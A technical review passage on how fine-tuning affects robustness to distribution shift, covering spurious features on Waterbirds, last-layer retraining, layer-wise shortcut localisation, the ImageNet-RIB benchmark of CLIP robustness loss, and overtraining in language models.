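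Training only a head can have a similar effect on natural images. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorts the images of each class by how strongly they show the cues that usually accompany that class, and measures effective robustness on subsets where those cues are missing or unusual. Training a head on ImageNet on top of CLIP's frozen features substantially reduced this robustness.

Pretraining on web images seems to make models robust to cues peculiar to the fine-tuning data, because models don't learn those cues from the web. This robustness is easy to lose, because fine-tuning on data that contain the shortcut rewards using it. Pretraining also gives models features that work on unfamiliar inputs, such as sketches and upside-down photographs. Fine-tuning can erode these features too, even when its data contain no shortcut, as in Kumar and colleagues' experiments.

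Pretraining does not make models robust to cues that are just as predictive on the web, such as snow behind a polar bear. The fully fine-tuned model's low score on Waterbirds, 27.1%, is not evidence of serious damage from fine-tuning, because the model started at 25.9%.

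## Retraining only the last layer on Waterbirds

CLIP's low worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds came from models that had never trained on it. Most work with Waterbirds instead fine-tunes a network on the dataset itself, usually a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and measures how much the network comes to rely on the background. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, list the sizes of the four groups:

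| Group | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,225 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,225 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. The minority groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land are harder to learn, because the training set has only 56 of them and 98.4% of its images with a land background show landbirds. Water is a weaker cue, since 14.8% of the training images with a water background show landbirds.

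Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy alongside a mean accuracy that weights each group by its share of the training set, so the mean measures in-distribution accuracy.

### Refitting the head on 532 images

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its mean accuracy was 98.1% and its worst-group accuracy 74.9%. They then threw away the head and trained a new one on data in which the background did not predict the bird. The procedure, known as last-layer retraining, goes as follows:

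1. Fine-tune the whole network on the training set, without using any group labels.
2. Take every image in the smallest validation group and the same number at random from each of the others. On Waterbirds this gives 133 images per group, or 532 in all.
3. Freeze the network, compute the features of these images and fit a new head to them by logistic regression.
4. Repeat with ten random balanced subsets and average the ten heads.

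A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, nearly four times the number of images in the balanced set, so many different heads would fit that set perfectly. To choose among them, the researchers penalise the absolute values of the head's weights, which pushes most of the weights to zero. The strength of the penalty is the only setting they tune.

They did the same on three other datasets. In CelebA the task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. In MNLI the shortcut is that hypotheses with words like "no" and "never" usually contradict the premise. In CivilComments the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is whether it mentions a group such as women or Muslims. The MNLI and CivilComments experiments use BERT.

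| Dataset | Worst group, fine-tuned | Worst group, new head | Mean, fine-tuned | Mean, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Mean accuracy falls because the shortcut is useful on data like the training set. The original head would be better for someone who expects to use the model on the same mix of backgrounds.

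The earlier example of the cow on grass shows why refitting the head can work. That cow's features for shape and ground were (1, 2), and a head fitted to it alone misclassified a cow on sand, whose features were (1, −2). Fitting the head to both cows requires v₁ + 2v₂ = 1 and v₁ − 2v₂ = 1, so v = (1, 0), and the model ignores the ground. The features didn't need to change, because they already represented shape and ground separately.

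The comparison with other methods slightly favours last-layer retraining. Group DRO, a standard method that gives more weight during training to whichever group has the highest loss, reached 91.4% on Waterbirds. It needs a group label for every training image but uses the validation images only to choose its settings. Last-layer retraining fits the last layer to the validation images, which include 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has group-labelled data should train on it, which is sensible advice, but the comparison is still unequal.

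Another of their baselines is fully fine-tuned on a balanced subset of the training set, which can contain at most 224 images because there are only 56 images of waterbirds on land. It reached 89.1%, compared with 74.9% for the network fine-tuned on all 4,795 images. Removing the shortcut from the fine-tuning data therefore gives most of the improvement without freezing any layers, as with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' 64 portraits.

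### Testing the network on birds without backgrounds

If the fine-tuned network still represents the bird well, it should classify the bird accurately without a misleading background. Kirichenko and colleagues made several versions of Waterbirds, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each, and tested each network on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey.

| Fine-tuning data | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
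|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% of images | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row never saw a counterexample during fine-tuning and failed badly on the minority groups, yet it recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as a network trained only on such images. The scores the network gives an image are also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This is consistent with the network using both cues, with the background outweighing the bird when they conflict.

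The last row is a reason to read worst-group accuracy with some care. A network fine-tuned only on grey backgrounds can't have learned the shortcut from its fine-tuning data, yet it scored only 75.2% on ordinary images. Some errors on the minority groups must come from unfamiliar background clutter or from associations learned on ImageNet.

The bird features could also have come from ImageNet, in which case the experiment shows only that fine-tuning didn't destroy them. To check whether networks learn core features in the presence of a shortcut, the researchers trained a small network without pretraining on images made of two halves. The top half showed the shortcut, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half showed what the network had to classify, which was a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the task. When the top half matched the label in every training image,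 worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three tasks. Refitting the head recovered high accuracy on the digits and the clothes, but not on the cars and trucks, which were too hard to tell apart compared with the shortcut. When the top half matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images, refitting came close to the best attainable accuracy on all three tasks.

### How much of the result comes from pretraining

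In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of every network in the same way so that they could compare the networks' features alone.

They first compared training methods on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 90.6% with group DRO. After refitting the last layer, it was 91.1% and 90.0%. On all six datasets they tried, none of the methods designed for robustness beat ordinary fine-tuning by more than one or two points once both had a refitted last layer. So group DRO's advantage comes almost entirely from a better last layer.

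They then refitted heads on pretrained networks that had not trained on Waterbirds at all:

| Network and pretraining data | New head on the pretrained features | New head after fine-tuning on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-21k | 94.0% | 94.3% |

Earlier work on Waterbirds lacked this before-and-after comparison. A network pretrained on ImageNet has no output for "waterbird", so researchers can't test it zero-shot, but they can test its features with a new last layer trained on balanced data. By that test, fine-tuning on the biased data improved the ResNet-50's features by 4.7 points, even though the last layer trained alongside them failed on the minority groups. The ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, had almost no room to improve, which is unsurprising given that ImageNet-21k has classes for many of the same bird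 species.

Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds is a poor main test of feature learning, which limits what its results can show about erosion. If the pretrained features nearly solve the task, fine-tuning need not change them much. On CelebA, satellite images and chest X-rays, fine-tuning improved the score after refitting the last layer for every network they tried. The best CelebA score was 88.3% without fine-tuning and 92.2% with it.

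Pretraining mattered a great deal on Waterbirds and the satellite images, where a ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive even after refitting. On CelebA, which has over 160,000 training images, the gap between pretrained and randomly initialized networks was much smaller. Across 78 networks on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy after refitting rose linearly with mean accuracy. Before refitting, it did not follow this trend, and many networks had about 20% worst-group accuracy regardless of their mean accuracy.

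The researchers also trained heads to predict the background instead of the bird. On Waterbirds, fine-tuning did not consistently make the background easier or harder to predict from the features. The pretrained features already contained the background information, and fine-tuning made the networks' predictions depend on it. On CelebA, many networks' features became less informative about gender during fine-tuning, even though their predictions relied on it.

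Chest X-rays were an exception. Refitting rarely improved those networks, apparently because their heads already weighted the features about as well as possible.

### When fine-tuning does make the features worse

The Waterbirds result depends on the labels being more reliable than the shortcut. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, explain why with a linear model. The label y depends on the core part of the input, x₁, and in training the shortcut part, x₂, depends on the label:

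y = x₁β + ε_core, and x₂ = yγ + ε_spu

Here β and γ are fixed directions, and the two ε terms are random noise with variances η²_core and η²_spu. At test time x₂ is only noise. Training error is lowest when the model predicts the label by mixing the two cues, with a share α on the core cue and 1 − α on the shortcut:

α = η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu)

This is the usual rule for combining two noisy measurements, in which the noisier one counts for less. If people often mislabel the birds but the background nearly always matches the label, the model will put most of its weight on the background.

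Suppose the network has merged both cues into a single feature in these proportions. A new head can only rescale that feature. Recovering the core cue at full strength means multiplying by 1/α, which also multiplies the shortcut's share, now pure noise, to (1 − α)/α = η²_core/η²_spu. The resulting error is

best possible error × (1 + η²_core/η²_spu)

If the core noise has a fifth of the variance of the shortcut noise, refitting ends within 20% of the best possible error. If it has five times the variance, the error could be up to six times the best possible. The 20% figure comes from an upper bound that Ye and colleagues prove for the error after long training when the core noise has the smaller variance. When it has the larger variance, they prove that the error stays above the best possible by an amount that grows with the ratio of the two variances.

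They tested this on Waterbirds by flipping a share of the labels in the training and refitting data while keeping the background's agreement with the label at 95%. The test labels stayed correct. The table gives worst-group accuracy after refitting. They defined groups by background alone, so the figures are not comparable with those above.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pretrained features, frozen | Freeze then Train |
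|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| 4% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 93.0% | 92.8% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 93.1% | 92.4% |

Fine-tuning improved the features when the labels were clean but harmed them once 6% of the labels were wrong, slightly more than the 5% of images with a misleading background. With 10% wrong, the harm was 5.5 points. This is the clearest case on Waterbirds of fine-tuning eroding something the pretrained network had, and retraining the last layer did not undo the harm. On CelebA, fine-tuning still helped slightly with 10% of the labels wrong.

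Their remedy, Freeze then Train, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained network and, without labels, summarises its features by their main directions of variation. These make up a quarter of the final features, and a second copy of the network, fine-tuned in the ordinary way, supplies the rest. Like weight averaging, the method protects the model by keeping part of the original.

It is hard to say how often real data fall on the wrong side of this line, because the threshold comes from labels flipped at random, whereas real labelling mistakes tend to cluster on difficult images. But in medicine, for example, doctors may disagree about a diagnosis more often than a treatment device on the X-ray is a misleading cue, and features fine-tuned on such labels could be worse than the pretrained ones.

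### Balancing the classes and training for longer

A practitioner who doesn't know the shortcut can still balance the classes, since that needs only the labels. Waterbirds has 3.3 landbirds for each waterbird, CelebA has 5.7 people without blond hair for each blond person, and CivilComments has 7.9 neutral comments for each toxic one. LaBonte and colleagues compared three common ways of evening this out:

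- subsetting, which discards examples of the larger class
- upsampling, which draws examples of the smaller class more often
- upweighting, which counts their loss more heavily

On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under upsampling and upweighting collapsed during fine-tuning and ended no higher than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe the networks overfit the minority group within the smaller class. CelebA has only 1,387 training images of blond men, and upsampling repeats them until the network has memorised them.

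Subsetting avoided the collapse on those datasets but hurt performance on Waterbirds, where cutting the landbirds down to the number of waterbirds also cuts the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. The best result there, a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%, came from discarding landbirds until there were two for each waterbird and then upsampling the waterbirds. Upsampling alone gave 79.9%.

The collapse appears to happen mostly in the last layer. Izmailov and colleagues saw the same decline when they reweighted classes, and stopping training early prevented it. But after they refitted the last layer, networks scored about the same whether training had stopped early or run to the end. Late in training, the last layer seems to give the shortcut more weight, while the features keep their information about the core cue.

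LaBonte and colleagues did find one trace of the imbalance in the features. Within a class, the minority group's feature vectors almost always spread more widely along their main direction of variation than the majority group's did, even after class balancing. The class with the larger imbalance usually also had the larger accuracy gap between its groups. This correlation was found in small networks and doesn't show that the spread causes the errors.

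### Which layers take up the shortcut

Last-layer retraining divides a network into the last layer and everything before it. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) divide the network into six blocks and study what each contributes to the errors that a shortcut causes.

The experiment uses two versions of Waterbirds. In the clean version, every bird has a random background, and in the skewed version, the background matches the bird in nearly every image. In the stronger of the two settings, 127 in 128 images get a matching background, so about one in 256 is a counterexample. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet had an error of 2.1% on clean test images after fine-tuning on the clean data and 18.2% after fine-tuning on the skewed data. The method tries to apportion this 16-point gap.

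The researchers train two networks side by side from the same starting weights. The first trains on clean data. After every step, they copy some of its blocks into the second network, whose remaining blocks train on a skewed version of the same images. Those remaining blocks therefore adapt step by step to blocks trained on clean data. Both networks use the same optimiser and number of updates, and only the data differ. The researchers also run the reverse experiment, in which the copied blocks come from the skewed network and the others train on clean data.

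For a network with features f and head c, this gives two quantities. Superscripts show which data each part trained on:

encoding = error(c_skewed, f_skewed) − error(c_skewed, f_clean)

forgetting = error(c_clean, f_skewed) − error(c_clean, f_clean)

The first line compares two heads trained on skewed data, so it measures how far the skewed features push a head towards the shortcut. The second compares two heads trained on clean data, so it measures how much worse the skewed features are for recognising the bird. The "forgetting" here is relative to a network fine-tuned on clean data, not to the pretrained network, so it may include things the network never learned.

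Adding blocks one at a time from the input gives each block's share. These are the figures for Waterbirds with the stronger skew:

| Share of the added error | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, ResNet-18 | 6.7% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 27.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Forgetting, ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 28.6% | 67.0% |
| Encoding, ConvNeXt-T | 7.2% | 2.6% | 15.0% | 62.4% | 13.0% | 0.2% |
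| Forgetting, ConvNeXt-T | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 79.8% |

Training the head on clean data removes 67% of the ResNet-18's added error, even with skewed features. This agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues. The remaining third, about five points, comes from the features, nearly all of it from the last block before the head.

The encoding rows are stronger evidence for the role of the features. When the features were trained on clean data, a head trained on skewed data made almost no extra errors on Waterbirds, so the head learned the shortcut only when the features favored it. Fixing the head therefore removes most of the problem and fixing the features removes nearly all of it, so it makes little sense to say that the shortcut is in one or the other.

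No single block accounts for the whole effect either. In block-by-block tests on CIFAR-10 images with a handwritten digit blended into the corner, the largest share of encoding for any one block was 76%, and the largest share of forgetting was only 10%. When one block trains on skewed data and the rest train on clean data, the other blocks can largely compensate.

The networks generally encode the shortcut in earlier blocks and forget the core feature in later ones, but the blocks that encode the shortcut vary. Vision transformers encoded the corner digit in their second and third blocks. All four architectures encoded gender in CelebA mostly in the fifth block, just before the head. Dataset and architecture together explained more than 80% of the variation in where the shortcut was encoded. The optimiser and the rarity of counterexamples explained over half of the variation in forgetting.

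These measurements also helped predict which blocks to freeze or train at a different learning rate to reduce reliance on the shortcut, though the best of these predictions explained only about half the variation in results. The measurements did not predict the effects of changing weight decay. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that a remedy aimed at particular layers must suit the dataset and the architecture.

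### Choosing layers by the type of shift

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, came to a similar conclusion from the practical side. They trained networks on one dataset, then adapted them to a shifted one using a small labelled sample, training one block at a time and freezing the rest. The best block depended on what had changed:

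| Shift | Best place to train | Best single block | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images (CIFAR-10-C) | First block | 82.8% | 79.9% |
| New subtypes of the same classes (Entity-30) | A middle block | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| Waterbirds, adapted on balanced groups | Head | 89.9% | 88.0% |
| CelebA, adapted on balanced groups | Head | 86.2% | 82.2% |

Their explanation is that the network should change only where the data have changed. If noise or blur distorts the pixels, the first layer can learn to undo the distortion and the later layers still work. If only the relation between features and labels has changed, as when the background stops predicting the bird, a new head is enough. They prove both points for small two-layer networks, and show that with few examples, training all the layers can do worse than training the right one, because the head overfits the sample. This resembles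 Kumar and colleagues' argument about feature distortion.

The gap on Waterbirds is within experimental noise, since each figure has a standard error of 1.2 points. Training the whole network on balanced data worked nearly as well as refitting the head, so the choice of data again mattered more than the choice of layers. Finding the best block also takes a separate training run for each block. Lee and colleagues tried setting each layer's learning rate automatically, based on the size of its gradient relative to its weights. This matched or beat training all the layers at one rate on every dataset, but did not do as well as training only the best block.

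### Misweighted features and distorted features

The results on Waterbirds suggest that fine-tuning preserves the robust features but weights them badly. This may not conflict with Kumar and colleagues' account of feature distortion, because the two concern different distribution shifts.

Feature distortion harms performance on test inputs outside the range of the fine-tuning data. The Waterbirds training set contains all four groups, and the test set only changes their proportions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this kind of shift in-support. Every kind of test image could therefore influence the features during fine-tuning, so the success of last-layer retraining on Waterbirds is not evidence against distortion on datasets whose test inputs fall outside the range of the training data.

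Refitting the head would work less well if fine-tuning had really distorted the features. In the worked example of feature distortion, fine-tuning from a head of 0 left the feature weights at (1.272, 1). A new head of 1 would give the right answer on the OOD input (0, 1), but would predict 1.27 instead of 1 for the training input (1, 0). With a single feature, no head is right for both inputs, so refitting only moves the error from the OOD input to the training input. In a network with thousands of features, a head that is right for both is more likely to exist, but it isn't guaranteed.

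Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet show some of these limits. They refitted the head of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on images with the textures removed, to make it classify by shape. On images whose shape and texture point to different classes, the share of its decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, while a network trained from scratch on such images reached 81.4%. Refitting also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 11 points. Refitting a head on images with shuffled backgrounds made the network rely much less on backgrounds, but its accuracy on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R improved only slightly, because backgrounds are not the main difference in that dataset.

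Last-layer retraining works best when someone knows the shortcut, has a few hundred examples where it fails, and starts from features that already represent the core cue. For Waterbirds, ImageNet pretraining supplies most of those features. CLIP's drop in accuracy on sketches and renditions after full fine-tuning is a different problem, because it came mostly from changes to the encoder and involves no single shortcut that a balanced dataset could counter.

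## Models pretrained on billions of images and fine-tuned on small datasets

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, but most people who adapt a pretrained model have far fewer. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, 2024) fine-tuned on much smaller sets, one with 7,500 images. The models pretrained on the most images lost the most accuracy on other data, and some ended up far less accurate than models that had started out worse. This seems to contradict the iWildCam results, where more pretraining images made fine-tuned models more robust. However, the size of the loss depends heavily on the optimiser and the learning rate.

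### How ImageNet-RIB works

The benchmark, ImageNet-RIB ("Robustness Inheritance Benchmark"), consists of eight variants of ImageNet. Five are the usual OOD test sets for ImageNet models. The other three alter ImageNet's validation photographs. ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing make them look like cartoons and drawings, and ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other corruptions.

The researchers measure a pretrained model's accuracy on all eight, fine-tune it on one, and test it again on the other seven. They repeat this with each variant as the fine-tuning set. The score for fine-tuning on variant i is the average change in accuracy on the others:

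RI_i = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ (A_i^(j) − A_pre^(j)), summed over all j other than i

Here n is 8, A_pre^(j) is the pretrained model's accuracy on variant j, and A_i^(j) is its accuracy on variant j after fine-tuning on variant i. The mean robustness improvement (mRI) is the average of the eight scores. An mRI of −5 means that fine-tuning on one variant lowers accuracy on the others by five points on average.

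ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch share images, and the three altered sets come from the same photographs, so fine-tuning on one variant can directly improve results on another. A small positive mRI is therefore weak evidence of better general robustness, but comparing models is still fair because they all have the same advantage.

### Results by pretraining data

The main experiments use ViT-B/16 networks that had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet after pretraining, so each had a head for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights on each variant for ten epochs. In the table, the "before" column is the average of the eight accuracies they list for each model, and the "after" column is that average plus the mRI.

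| First pretraining data | Images | Before | After | mRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with AugReg | 1.3 million | 42.7% | 44.0% | +1.3 |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 50.1% | 50.0% | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-21k, with AugReg | 14 million | 57.8% | 52.3% | −5.5 |
| OpenAI's data | 400 million | 60.6% | 22.6% | −38.0 |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion | 61.5% | 23.4% | −38.1 |

The two models pretrained on web images scored highest before fine-tuning, but afterwards they scored about 20 points below the model trained only on ImageNet. Their higher starting scores can explain little of this drop. The ImageNet-21k model trained with AugReg, a recipe that combines altered copies of the images with regularisation, started within four points of the LAION-2B model and lost only 5.5 points.

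The extra round of training on ImageNet could have caused the damage. To check, the researchers took CLIP models straight from pretraining, used the caption vectors as the head, and fine-tuned them on the same eight variants.

| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Zero-shot | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 50.2% | 19.0% |
| OpenAI's data | 48.8% | 16.3% |
| LAION-2B | 53.5% | 16.1% |

The LAION-2B model went from 3.3 points ahead of the LAION-400M model to 2.9 points behind it. Another table in the paper lists mRI values that fit these figures only if the LAION-400M and OpenAI labels are swapped, so one of the tables probably has a mistake. LAION-400M finishes ahead of LAION-2B either way.

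Fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of the smaller ViT-B/32 by 7.3 points after pretraining on LAION-100M, 23.8 on LAION-400M and 33.0 on LAION-2B. The LAION-100M model finished at about 31%, twice the accuracy of the LAION-2B model, though it had started ten points lower. Two ResNet-50 CLIP models pretrained on 12 and 15 million images also lost little, but they started at only 21% and 15%, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

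The architecture matters as well as the data. A ConvNeXt pretrained on LAION-2B lost 16.9 points, less than half the loss of the ViT-B/16 pretrained on the same data.

### Remedies on the LAION-2B model

Several methods that had preserved robustness in earlier studies did little to preserve it here. The table shows the mRI of the ViT-B/16 first pretrained on LAION-2B. The last column gives its accuracy on ImageNet-R after fine-tuning on those same images, so it measures only how closely each method fitted them. Accuracy before fine-tuning was 68.8%.

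| Method | mRI | Accuracy on ImageNet-R after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | −38.1 | 99.8% |
| LP-FT | −37.1 | 99.8% |
| Distillation from the starting model | −33.9 | 99.8% |
| Starting and fine-tuned weights, averaged half and half | −21.6 | 87.6% |
| Average of four models | −17.9 | 89.5% |
| EWC | −12.5 | 89.3% |
| LoRA | −3.6 | 79.8% |
| Linear probing | −2.0 | 88.4% |

EWC (elastic weight consolidation) penalises changes to the weights, most strongly for those that mattered most to the old task. Another method averages four models: the starting model and the versions produced by full fine-tuning, distillation and EWC. Averaging worked best for the model pretrained on ImageNet alone, with an mRI of +3.9. For the LAION-2B model, training only the head worked far better, and it fitted ImageNet-R about as well as EWC or averaging did.

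Hwang and colleagues don't explain why LP-FT failed, but Kumar and colleagues' theory suggests a reason. LP-FT guards against a poor starting head, but these models already had a head trained on all of ImageNet. A fitted head also protects the features only if it leaves little error to correct. After linear probing, the LAION-2B model still misclassified 12% of its ImageNet-R training images and 23% of its ImageNet-A training images, so the second stage of LP-FT could still change the features considerably to correct those errors.

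Weight averaging did worse than Wortsman and colleagues' results would suggest. In their experiments, the averaged model always did at least as well as the average of the two models' accuracies. Here the starting model's change is 0 by definition and the fine-tuned model's is −38.1, so their average is −19.05, but the averaged network's change was −21.6. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned model reached 100% accuracy on that set, while the averaged network reached only 46.5%, compared with the starting model's 41.5%. Fine-tuning had evidently moved the weights so far that averaging them with the starting weights no longer produced a good model.

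Hwang and colleagues also tried other mixtures. The best for the LAION-2B model, 90% starting weights and 10% fine-tuned weights, gave −2.4. They chose this ratio by test accuracy, which gave it an unfair advantage, but it was still slightly worse than not fine-tuning.

### Tests of possible causes

Overfitting to the small fine-tuning sets does not seem to explain the loss of robustness. The web-pretrained models fitted their fine-tuning data more slowly than the ImageNet-21k model with AugReg, and they lost their robustness early in training. Holding out a fifth of the data and stopping at the best validation accuracy did not help, and left the LAION-2B model with an mRI of −40.4.

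The style of the images might also matter, because several variants contain sketches, cartoons or drawings. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models on ImageNet's validation photographs. The LAION-2B model's accuracy fell from 41.5% to 12.6% on ImageNet-A, and by about 32 points on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch. Its accuracy also fell by 28 points on ImageNet-Drawing, although that variant consists of altered copies of the photographs the model had just trained on. The ImageNet-21k model with AugReg lost at most four points on any variant.

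This experiment also counts against missing classes as an explanation, because the validation photographs cover all 1,000 classes. Missing classes could matter for the variants that cover only 200, since earlier work that Hwang and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning on some classes lowers accuracy on the others, mostly by miscalibrating the outputs and without much damage to the features.

The size of the fine-tuning set did matter. The researchers fine-tuned the zero-shot LAION-2B model on samples of ImageNet's training set with different numbers of images per class. Small samples sharply lowered accuracy on both ImageNet and the variants, and larger ones did less harm. Changing the learning rate or the number of epochs did not remove the effect. The model pretrained on ImageNet alone, however, improved on small samples of the variants.

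The researchers also compared each layer's features before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet-R to find which part of the network caused the collapse. They measured similarity with CKA, as Trivedi and colleagues did. In the web-pretrained models, the features changed more and the change began in earlier layers. It was especially large at one layer in the sixth of the network's twelve blocks. When the researchers froze that layer, the mRI fell from −38.1 to −50.1. Freezing it should have helped if it caused the collapse, so the shift in that layer is more likely a symptom than the cause.

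### The optimiser changes the size of the loss

All of these results come from stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.001, a standard setting for ImageNet classifiers. People who fine-tune CLIP usually use AdamW with a learning rate of around 0.00001. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a few very large gradients can produce very large steps. AdamW divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which keeps most steps close to the learning rate.

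With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model's mRI was −4.8 instead of −38.1, and the model still fitted 99.7% of its fine-tuning images. OpenAI's model had an mRI of −5.7, and the two models pretrained on ImageNet data had +1.7 and −2.2. The web-pretrained models therefore still ranked last on change, but not on final score. The LAION-2B model finished at about 56.7%, whereas the model pretrained on ImageNet alone started at 42.7%, so even a 1.7-point gain would bring it only to 44.4%.

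The reversal among the zero-shot models disappears too. Subtracting the AdamW losses from the starting accuracies gives these figures:

| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Zero-shot | After SGD at 0.001 | After AdamW at 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 50.2% | 19.0% | 48.0% |
| OpenAI's data | 48.8% | 16.3% | 47.9% |
| LAION-2B | 53.5% | 16.1% | 50.9% |

Neither a small learning rate nor AdamW is enough by itself to preserve robustness. With SGD at learning rates down to 0.00005, the LAION-2B model lost its robustness more slowly, but by the time it had fitted the data, its mRI was well below the −5.5 of the ImageNet-21k model with AugReg. With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001, every model lost at least 30 points, including those pretrained only on ImageNet data, and the zero-shot CLIP models fitted only 28% to 51% of their fine-tuning images.

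The benchmark supports only the claim that CLIP models pretrained on web-scale data are easier to damage, and that settings an ImageNet-pretrained model tolerates can ruin them. It does not show that pretraining on billions of images leaves a model worse off after fine-tuning on a small dataset. Even the link to scale weakens with AdamW. OpenAI's zero-shot model lost only 0.9 points, compared with 2.2 for the LAION-400M model and 2.6 for the LAION-2B model, and gaps that small could easily come from something other than the number of images. How much the choice of fine-tuning set matters also depends on the training settings, since the AdamW runs used the same small datasets and lost little.

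### Forgetting or shortcut uptake

Nearly all the evidence here points to forgetting. SGD fine-tuning lowered the LAION-2B model's accuracy on ImageNet itself by 28.5 points on average, while it raised the accuracy of the model pretrained on ImageNet alone by 0.6. The test with validation photographs also makes a new shortcut unlikely, because those photographs come from the same source as the ImageNet images the model had already trained on.

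The clearest case is an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ViT-B/32 CLIP models on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 types of car, and then tested them on ImageNet and its variants. The model pretrained on LAION-2B fell from 66.6% to 6.8% accuracy on ImageNet, while the one pretrained on LAION-100M fell only from 52.5% to 43.9%. Learning a shortcut for telling cars apart can't explain why a model stops recognising unrelated objects such as lemons and polar bears.

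Last-layer retraining on ordinary ImageNet images would show how much of the lost ability the features still hold.

### Longer pretraining in language models

ImageNet-RIB compares models that differ in many ways besides the amount of pretraining data. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this problem by using checkpoints from a single pretraining run of OLMo-1B, an open language model with a billion weights. They fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, choosing the learning rate separately for each.

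The base model kept improving until pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations, the 3-trillion-token model scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. It did no better than a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining". The effect is much smaller than the collapse in ImageNet-RIB, and they did not find it in a model with seven billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

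To find the cause, they pretrained small models from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more harm to models with more pretraining. When they fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate, the loss of ability on web text also grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. Early in pretraining, the base model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so more pretraining still gives a better model after noise or fine-tuning. Later, sensitivity grows faster, and more pretraining gives a worse model after either change.

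Their theory uses a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Let σ_n be the strength of the n-th feature, d the number of inputs, and γ the size of the noise. Learning the n-th feature then changes the error of the noisy model by at least

(2dγ² − σ_n) · σ_n

A new feature of strength σ_n removes an error of σ_n², but noise in its weights adds 2dγ²σ_n. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5, so a feature of strength 1 lowers the error by 0.5, while one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Longer pretraining adds progressively weaker features, so beyond some point each new feature adds more error than it removes. Fine-tuning on a sufficiently different task has a similar effect, because it overwrites features that a less trained model never had.

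Penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights delays this point in the theory but makes the model worse at the new task. Springer and colleagues suggest LP-FT and WiSE-FT as remedies but don't test them. The two methods' results in ImageNet-RIB are not encouraging, though the collapse there may have a different cause.

### Why larger steps do more damage

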